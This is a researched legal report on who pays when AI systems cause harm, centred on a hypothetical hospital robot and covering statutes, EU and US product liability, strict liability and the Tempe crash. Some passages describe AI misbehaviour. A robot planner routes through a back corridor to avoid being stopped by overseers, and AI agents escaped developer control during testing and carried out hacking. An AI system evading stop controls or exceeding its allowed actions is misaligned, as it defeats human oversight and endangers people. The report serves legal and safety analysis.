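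To test persistence, Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a small web server with a login and caused failures along the way, such as a corrupted configuration file. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. They interpret this as the kind of purposeful behaviour from which courts infer intent in people. A chess program also never switches to another game, so persistence may show only that the designers gave the system a goal.

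Critics say that attributing intent to an AI system makes it a legal person under another name. Gervais and Nay reply convincingly that attribution applies to one legal doctrine at a time, gives the system no rights and leaves a human or company to pay. A more important objection for the nurse is that negligence does not require intent, so the five factors add little to a claim about a collision. They would be more useful in a fraud case, where intent is an element, or against a company that blames its system's independence for what went wrong.

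### Layers of human choice

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, denies that a machine's independence breaks the link to human decisions. Every machine-learning system starts with an objective that a person chose, and people make further choices at each later stage. Hilbert numbers the layers from 0 to 4. In the hospital they would look like this:

| Layer | Human choices in the hospital case |
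|---|---|
| 0. Objective | The software firm's training objective and the robotics company's cost function |
| 1. Training | The corridor recordings the software firm used |
| 2. Deployment | The robotics company's safety settings, and the hospital's choice of corridors and speeds |
| 3. Use | The pharmacist's delivery request |
| 4. Continuing care | What the hospital and the robotics company did about near misses |

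At each layer, a court would ask whether the choice is attributable to that party, whether it caused the harm, and what share of the blame it deserves. A party's share is larger when its intent about the outcome was more specific and the harm was more foreseeable. Hilbert compares a model to a fair die, whose maker does not choose any single roll but does choose the number of sides and knows that long streaks will sometimes occur. The chain of choices would break only if a system replaced its goals with ones that nobody could trace to human input, and Hilbert says no existing system can do that.

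An unbroken chain includes everybody, since the pharmacist's request and the hospital's decision to buy beds were both deliberate acts that led to the collision. Liability therefore has to depend on Hilbert's grading by specificity and foreseeability, and the parties are again left arguing about what each of them could have expected. Hilbert also admits that courts lack good ways of splitting liability among many contributors and of proving fault inside an opaque model. One suggested remedy is to presume that the system was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

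### Recent statutes, bills and lawsuits

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the system caused the harm autonomously. Most of the new law in this area concerns language-model agents, but AB 316 also covers AI that acts in physical surroundings, so it would apply to the hospital robot if the collision happened in California. The robotics company could not defend itself simply by saying that the planner chose the route. The nurse would still have to prove the rest of the claim, and the company could still argue that the accident was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause it, or that the hospital was at fault.

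Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill called the *AI Agent Accountability Act* on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) described what would follow if it did. The bill would not help the nurse, because it covers only hacking, but its test for developers resembles negligence, and a legislature could write the same test for machines that can injure people.

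California's attorney general filed *California v. OpenAI* on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, and no court has ruled on the claims, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. It wants court orders and civil penalties. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

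Public nuisance requires harm or danger to a community or a considerable number of people, so one collision in a corridor would not qualify. The state's way of proving foreseeability could still apply to robots. The state relies on OpenAI's warnings about AI cyberattacks and its report that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A robotics company's near-miss records could help the nurse prove foreseeability in the same way. Using records this way gives companies a reason to keep fewer, unless courts also hold missing records against them, as Yao recommends.

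*Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) suggests that the user may be responsible for what an AI agent does. Perplexity's AI agent shops on Amazon's website for its customers, and Amazon won an order blocking the agent while their dispute continued. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order and sent the case back to the lower court. It found that, on the facts before it, the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

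The robotics company might argue by analogy that the pharmacist drove the robot down the corridor, but this would be a weak argument. The judges were interpreting the word "access" in a hacking statute, at a preliminary stage. The customer in that case had asked the agent to carry out specific acts on the site, whereas the pharmacist asked for a delivery and had no say in how the robot passed the bed. It also matters little in negligence who started the machine, since a company can be liable for careless design either way.

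## Liability for a defective product and liability without fault

Product liability depends on the product's condition rather than the company's conduct. If the hospital robot was defective and the defect broke the nurse's wrist, the robot's maker has to pay, however careful its engineers were. The nurse can usually bring this claim even where workers' compensation bars a suit against the employer.

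### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has had a law of this kind since 1985. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The directive as first published covered only products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so neither law would have covered a robot sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this.

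Anyone who suffers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damage to private property can claim. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim, so the fund that paid for the nurse's treatment could pursue the robotics company. The directive does not cover purely financial loss.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, including a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The robotics company therefore has to design for an overseer who is looking at another robot, and it cannot make an unsafe robot safe by putting a warning in the manual.

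### Is a licensed world model a component?

Software is a product under the directive, regardless of how the customer receives it. The maker of a finished product is liable for every defective component it built in or allowed others to add. This removes much of the nurse's difficulty in tracing the bad plan to its cause, because the internal state, the forecast and the cost function are all parts of the robot. The robotics company would still need to trace the cause to recover its payment from the software firm.

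The nurse can also sue the maker of a defective component, which can be intangible. A world model that runs inside the robot seems to qualify, since the directive treats AI systems as software and their providers as manufacturers. Because the robot runs the model to choose its movements, the model is closer to a design file that controls a 3D printer, which the directive treats as a product, than to e-books or bare source code, which it excludes as mere information. The software firm might still argue that the exclusion applies because its model is only a file of numbers.

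The firm has a better defence if the fault lies in the robot's design or in the robotics company's instructions. It could argue that the company compressed the model, gave the encoder too little history or drove the robot too fast for any forecast to help. The firm must prove this.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity. A university that published a world model would probably be exempt, but a company that charges for a licence would not. If the developer is exempt, the robotics company is still liable for defects in the model it built into its product.

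A model that the robotics company used only for training is harder to classify. *The rise of Physical AI* (Basdevant, 2026) lists the simulation provider among the parties whose work may give rise to liability. But the directive defines a component as something integrated into a product or connected with it, and a training simulator never enters the robot. The simulator's maker could probably avoid this kind of claim even if the robot learned in the simulator to speed past beds.

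The hospital normally has no liability under the directive, because it only uses the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot without the robotics company's consent, for example by removing a speed limiter, and put it back to work. It would then be liable for any defect related to the modification.

### Updates

Under the 1985 rules, a company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software within the manufacturer's control, or by a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

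If the robotics company sells a safe robot in 2027 and sends it a retrained model in 2029 that makes it pass beds faster, the company is liable for a collision that results. It may also be liable if it never sends an update that the robot needs to stay safe, but not if the hospital failed to install an update that the company supplied.

Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. But a substantial modification, such as a large enough update or a change caused by an AI system's continued learning, makes it a new product with a new ten-year period. By the same reasoning, a robot sold before December 2026 could come under the new rules after a major retraining, though courts have yet to decide this.

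### Disclosure, presumptions and defences

The nurse must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If the nurse presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents, such as a readable account of the planner's log.

Several presumptions then reduce what the nurse has to prove. A court must presume a defect if:

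- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm

If the robot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. If the complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, the nurse has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

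The obvious-malfunction rule would apply to a robot that drove into a nurse standing in full view. It is less likely to apply if the nurse steps out from behind a bed, because the company can argue that a human porter might have hit the nurse too. The rule on excessive difficulty is more useful in that case. The nurse also avoids the earlier problem of showing that a skipped test would have revealed the danger, since the nurse does not need to prove that anyone skipped a test.

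The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the robot was under its control. It is not enough that the company itself did not know about the defect. The lack of an adequate benchmark for world models would not be enough either, because pushing a dummy out from behind a bed would have exposed the defect.

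### How far the member states have got

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress.

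Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not yet published a draft on 4 December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

A person cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country that has missed the deadline, the nurse would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, or sue the state for failing to act.

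National laws will also differ, although the directive aims at uniform rules. Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

German courts can order third parties as well as defendants to disclose evidence. A nurse who sued only the robotics company could obtain evidence from the software firm. If the firm refused, the court could impose penalties but could not presume a defect. An independent expert can examine source code or training data for trade secrets before the other side sees the material.

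That extension was controversial. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing in April at which the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament had the power to extend disclosure to third parties. Consumer advocates wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Wagner saw little need for one, because a company that expects a disclosure order already has an incentive to show its evidence and discourage a hopeless claim.

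The United Kingdom may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed this change on 8 October. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Design defects in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the states use two main tests for a defective design.

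Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Many courts also protect bystanders, so the nurse would not have to be the robot's user. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that jurors may rely on ordinary expectations only where they know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. Jurors may know that a robot should not hit someone standing in front of it, but may have no firm expectation about how it should handle people hidden behind beds.

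Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer design would have been worth its cost. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The test resembles the Hand test, but applies to the product instead of the company's conduct. California is more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

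A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. The robotics company might have told the hospital that its robots cannot see behind beds, but that does little to protect a nurse who never hears the warning. American courts also generally expect a company to remove a danger by design where it reasonably can.

### Is software a product in the United States?

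The robot is a product in every state because it is a physical object. The nurse can therefore sue the robotics company over the planner's behaviour without settling whether software is a product. That question matters for the claim against the software firm.

Courts have differed on whether information and software count as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might resemble the charts. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a risk-assessment tool used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. The trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed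 product claims over defects in the chatbot app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

A world model in a robot resembles a chart more than a book, because the robot acts on its content without a person reading it. Even so, the software firm would have another defence as a component supplier. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A firm that only licensed out a sound general model would usually not be liable.

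A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products and hold providers liable for users' injuries even if the providers took all reasonable care, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Neither house has passed the bill.

### A planner that acts on a wrong prediction

No world model predicts perfectly, so a wrong prediction is not in itself a defect. A design is defective if it leaves too little margin for the errors a reasonable maker would expect. Under the EU directive, a better product does not in itself show that an earlier one was defective, so a more accurate world model released next year would not alone decide the nurse's case.

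The nurse's lawyer could propose two alternative designs. The first is a model retrained to realistically estimate the probability that someone is hidden from view. To prove that this would have worked, an expert would need the model, the training data and probably weeks of testing. The second is a planner that treats unseen space as unknown and slows the robot near it. An expert could test this design with a dummy and a tape measure, and the claim would be against the robotics company, which wrote the planner.

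Suppose the new planner costs $2 million to develop and the company's robots make 36.5 million trips over five years. Development costs about 5 cents per trip, and the extra minute of travel costs 20 cents, as before. If a collision does $40,000 of harm, the new planner is worth its cost when it prevents at least one collision in about 157,000 trips. A company with fewer robots would have to spread the development cost over fewer trips, so it would have a stronger defence.

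### A planner with no workable stop control

A missing stop control is probably easier to prove defective than a bad forecast. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines, and a robot that breaks the rule is presumably defective under the directive. In the United States, a stop button is an obvious alternative design. If a button costs $500 per robot and an injury costs $40,000, the buttons pay for themselves by preventing one injury per 80 robots over their working lives.

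But the nurse must also show that the missing button caused the injury. The company could rebut any presumption that it did, because an overseer who needs 2.3 seconds to intervene could not have stopped a robot that was one metre away and moving at full speed.

The result is different if harm builds up slowly. Suppose a robot pins a patient against a wall and keeps pushing because its world model predicts that the obstacle will give way. A stop button within a colleague's reach would have limited the injury, so the company would be liable at least for the harm done after someone could have pressed it.

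A product may also have a stop control that is ineffective because the planner avoids the people who can use it. The robot described earlier took the back corridor because its cost function penalised being stopped in the main one. Scoring a stopped trip the same as a completed one would be an inexpensive alternative design, although this method has the flaws that Soares and colleagues identified.

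Under the EU directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the robot to avoid supervision. A patient injured in the back corridor would still have to show that an overseer with a camera there would have acted in time.

### The AI LEAD Act

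Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. Hawley argued that parents should be able to sue over AI, just as they can sue the maker of a toy car that injures their child, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still in committee.

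The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would let people sue in federal court and treat every AI system as a product. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. Claimants would have to identify a reasonable alternative design unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. A system that broke a safety regulation would automatically be defective, though compliance would not prove that it was safe.

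The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines an AI system to include any software that makes predictions for a given objective and affects decisions in real environments. This would almost certainly include a licensed world model, so the software firm would lose the argument that it does not sell a product.

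The hospital would be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the robot, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It could then seek repayment from the developer. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

Unlike the EU directive, the bill gives the nurse no new right to disclosure, although American courts already allow extensive exchange of evidence. Under the bill, courts would also ask whether the product was defective when it was sold or distributed, so the nurse might have to argue that a faulty update was a new distribution.

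Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party could be, for example, a nurse hit by a robot that someone else bought.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 as a companion to the Product Liability Directive. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

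The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it later that year. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) connects the decision to worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation.

The withdrawal matters most in claims against deployers. A visitor injured by the robot can use the Product Liability Directive's presumptions against the robotics company, but must rely on national fault rules against the hospital. If the hospital caused the injury by deciding to run robots at full speed past its new, taller beds, EU law does not help the visitor prove it.

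### The case for liability without a defect

A robot may injure someone without being defective. If a company takes every worthwhile precaution and one trip in 400,000 still ends in a collision, neither negligence nor product liability would compensate the victim. Some lawyers therefore argue that certain uses of AI should carry strict liability for any harm.

American law already imposes liability without fault for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

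The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable abilities should be subject to strict liability. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer skipped a particular precaution, but seldom whether it should have built or released the system at all. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to consider both questions, because it must pay for harm the system causes even when it took reasonable precautions.

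Weil also addresses disasters so large that no company could pay for them or insure against them. He would allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer was running such a risk. They would not require malice or recklessness. In the simplest version, if a system has a probability $p_u$ of causing an uninsurable loss $L_u$, and a probability $p_c$ of causing a smaller accident that leads to a claim, the punitive award in that claim would be

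$$D = \frac{p_u L_u}{p_c}$$

A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 million. If the chance of a smaller accident is one in 1,000, dividing the expected cost by that chance gives an award of $1 billion. The main difficulty is that a court would have to estimate $p_u$, the probability of the disaster, when no such disaster has ever happened. An estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large.

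This argument does not apply well to the hospital robot. Its worst accidents are insurable, so $D$ would be close to zero, and a court would probably find that a delivery robot moving at walking pace does not pose a highly significant risk when its operators take care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical by rail, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. The robotics company would likewise argue that speed limits could have prevented an accident.

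Another argument for strict liability fits the robot better. David Vladeck's *Machines without Principals* (2014) proposes strict liability for driverless-car accidents that nobody can explain, because the victim is blameless, the maker can spread the cost across its customers, and both sides avoid an expensive search for a defect. The nurse's case involves such a search, through an internal state that nobody can read.

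### The case against

Opponents most often object that liability slows innovation. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, while Republican senators warned against falling behind China, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Germany's chamber of commerce has similarly warned that the new product liability law could make products more expensive and Germany less attractive to businesses.

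Vladeck replies that a predictable rule may encourage investment. Similarly, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think, in *Catastrophic Liability*, that strict documentation rules helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty over liability. For the hospital robot, the direct cost would be small. One $40,000 injury in 400,000 trips adds 10 cents to each trip, although legal fees and inflated claims could add more.

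A stronger objection is that strict liability can discourage the adoption of machines that reduce total injuries. Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that when a machine replaces a person and is safer, the law should judge the machine under negligence, as it would the person.

Suppose human porters injure someone once in 100,000 trips, four times as often as the robots. The injuries they cause cost an average of 40 cents per trip, but the hospital pays only when a porter was careless. If a robot trip is 5 cents cheaper to run but adds 10 cents in strict liability, the hospital will keep its porters whenever fewer than one in eight of the injuries they cause leads to a payment. Above that share, it will switch to the safer robots. Abbott's objection therefore depends on how many injuries caused by people go uncompensated. Making the hospital strictly liable for injuries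 caused by porters as well would remove the distortion.

The remaining objection is that the user may be better placed than the developer to prevent harm. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability gives injurers, but not fully compensated victims, a reason to consider how much of a risky activity to undertake. Similarly, if the software firm always pays for injuries, the hospital can save time by running robots quickly past beds and bear none of the cost.

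This is a good argument against strict liability for the software firm alone, since the firm cannot set speeds in a hospital it has never seen. It is a weaker argument against strict liability for the hospital or for the robotics company, which can build a speed limit into every robot. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal.

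### What the nurse would have to prove

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Yes, by a particular company or person | No, though many US states require a reasonable alternative design | No |
| Defect | No | Yes, though an EU court may presume it | No |
| Cause | The careless act caused the injury | The defect caused the injury, which an EU court may presume | The activity caused the injury |
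| Other conditions | The defendant owed a duty of care | The defendant made or supplied the product | The law treats the activity as abnormally dangerous |
| Hardest point for the nurse | Finding who was careless | Showing that a robot should expect people it cannot see | Persuading a court or legislature to extend the rule to delivery robots |

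## How the power to override shifts who pays

If a hospital names someone to oversee a robot and the robot injures a nurse, the robotics company can argue that the robot was safe as long as somebody watched it, and that the overseer failed to watch it properly. Without an overseer, the nurse's lawyer would examine the robot and the managers who put it in the corridor. If a court finds the overseer careless, the hospital pays under vicarious liability, even though it may have hired the overseer to reduce its risk.

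Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, notes that some AI systems need a person to function and others need one to catch malfunctions, but that a person can also legally protect the company that built the system. Contracts that require customers to supervise AI they cannot understand can have the same effect. The protection is strongest when the supervisor is also the person injured, as a driver may be. In a minority of US states, an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing, and in the others fault reduces the award.

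### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The wings' angle to the airflow became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and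 mentioned only later that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Operators do not always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians had no way to know the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

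She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and she chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. But she argues that public blame can influence courts through news coverage and official reports. It can also discourage people from using their legal rights if they believe they were at fault.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo, was running Uber's driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

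| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
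| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. In the six-stage scheme, this is a failure of state and memory that made the prediction wrong. The software also had no rule for predicting that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect it.

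Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. They had also programmed the car to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision completely, not merely to reduce the force of an impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

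The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Drivers in the takeover studies described earlier needed 2.72 seconds on average, with an alert. An attentive driver would therefore have had a fair chance of stopping in time, and a very good chance of at least slowing the car.

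Uber knew before the crash that its drivers were sometimes distracted. In the 11 months to February 2018 it caught 18 of them using phones and dismissed nine, but it seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. It had also removed the second employee from each car about five months before the crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing causes. The NTSB's findings do not determine legal fault, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

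Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018). The local prosecutors passed the criminal case to another county because they had worked with Uber before. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part and returned the case. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

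Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road. The case still fits much of Elish's description, because she was the only person convicted and had no part in the decisions about braking, classification or staffing. An employer can pay damages on an overseer's behalf, but the overseer must serve any criminal sentence personally.

Drivers of privately owned cars face a similar risk. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, left a Los Angeles freeway, ran a red light and killed two people. The driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation, and the victims' families sued both the driver and Tesla, according to TRT World's *While Tesla driver's case ends, autopilot's ethical questions persist*.

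### A model of developer and overseer care

Where the loss falls matters both for fairness to the overseer and because the party who bears the loss has a reason to prevent it. Suppose the hospital's robots have a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The robotics company, as developer, can halve that chance by spending $3,000 a year. The hospital can pay $4,000 a year for an attentive overseer, who catches 30% of the errors that would otherwise cause the loss.

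| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Total cost if attention catches 30% | Total cost if attention catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer's only | $3,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Attention only | $4,000 | $11,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | $7,000 | $10,500 | $7,500 |

In the 30% case, if the hospital bears the loss, the developer gains nothing by spending $3,000 on precautions. Attention would save the hospital $3,000 but costs $4,000, so the hospital does not pay for it either, and the total stays at $10,000. If the developer bears the loss, it spends $3,000 to save $5,000, and the total falls to $8,000. Splitting the loss equally also fails, because the developer would save only $2,500 by spending $3,000, so nobody would take precautions.

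If attention caught 90% of errors, attention alone would be cheapest, at $5,000. The hospital would pay for attention if it bore the loss. If the developer bore the loss, the hospital would have no reason to do so, and the total cost would be $8,000. With these costs, the developer should bear the loss when attention catches less than 60% of errors, and the hospital should bear it when attention catches more.

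A legislature therefore needs to estimate how well overrides work before choosing a rule. The estimate may differ between hazards on the same robot, since overseers cope better with hazards that develop slowly than with those hidden around blind corners.

### Bargaining, empty pockets and hidden care

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if parties can bargain freely, they will reach the cheapest arrangement no matter who is liable at the start. In the 30% case, a hospital that bears the loss would gain $5,000 from the developer's precaution, which costs $3,000. If the hospital pays the developer an amount between the two to take the precaution, both gain, and the total cost falls to $8,000 without a change in the law.

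Bargaining is harder when a precaution serves many customers. If 200 hospitals use the robot and the $3,000 is each hospital's share of one $600,000 project, no hospital would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Htin uses a related argument for placing more of the burden on developers. Guido Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" principle assigns liability to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and Htin thinks building an understandable system once costs much less than having every customer supervise an opaque one.

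Making the developer liable achieves little if the developer cannot pay. A firm with assets of $A$ can lose no more than $A$, so halving a 2% chance is worth at most $0.01A$ to it. It will spend $3,000 only if

$$0.01A > 3{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad A > 300{,}000$$

A smaller firm would skip the precaution even under full liability. If the hospital had to pay any damages the developer could not, it would have a reason to choose a solvent supplier or to require insurance.

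Care can also be hard to observe. A hospital that pays for better testing may not be able to tell whether the developer did it, and the developer cannot see whether the overseer is monitoring the system. Liability for the outcome avoids this problem because the liable party pays whether or not anyone can prove what it did. But if two parties split the loss, each share may be too small to motivate enough care.

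Suppose attention costs only $1,000 and still catches 30% of errors. Both precautions are now worthwhile, and together they bring the total cost to $7,500. If the two parties split the loss, the developer must bear about 86% of it before its precaution saves it money, and the hospital must bear 67%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no split gives both parties a financial reason to take their precautions.

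*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Steven Shavell, 2020) proposes a way around this for self-driving cars by having the parties to an accident pay damages to the state. In the hospital, the developer could compensate the nurse while the hospital paid the same amount into a public fund, so that each faced the whole loss. But together they would pay twice the loss from every accident, which would give them a strong reason to hide accidents.

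### Economic models of robot accidents

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose a different rule, "manufacturer residual liability", in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Operators and victims bear the losses that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer bears all the others. This gives operators a reason to be careful and manufacturers a reason to invest in safer robots.

The rule leads to the cheapest arrangement in each of the cases above if the court knows how well attention works. When attention costs $4,000 and prevents $3,000 of harm, an inattentive overseer is not negligent, so the developer bears the loss and takes its precaution. When attention catches 90% of errors, skipping it is negligent, so the hospital pays for it. When attention costs $1,000, the hospital pays for it to avoid being negligent, and the developer still takes its precaution because it bears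 the remaining losses.

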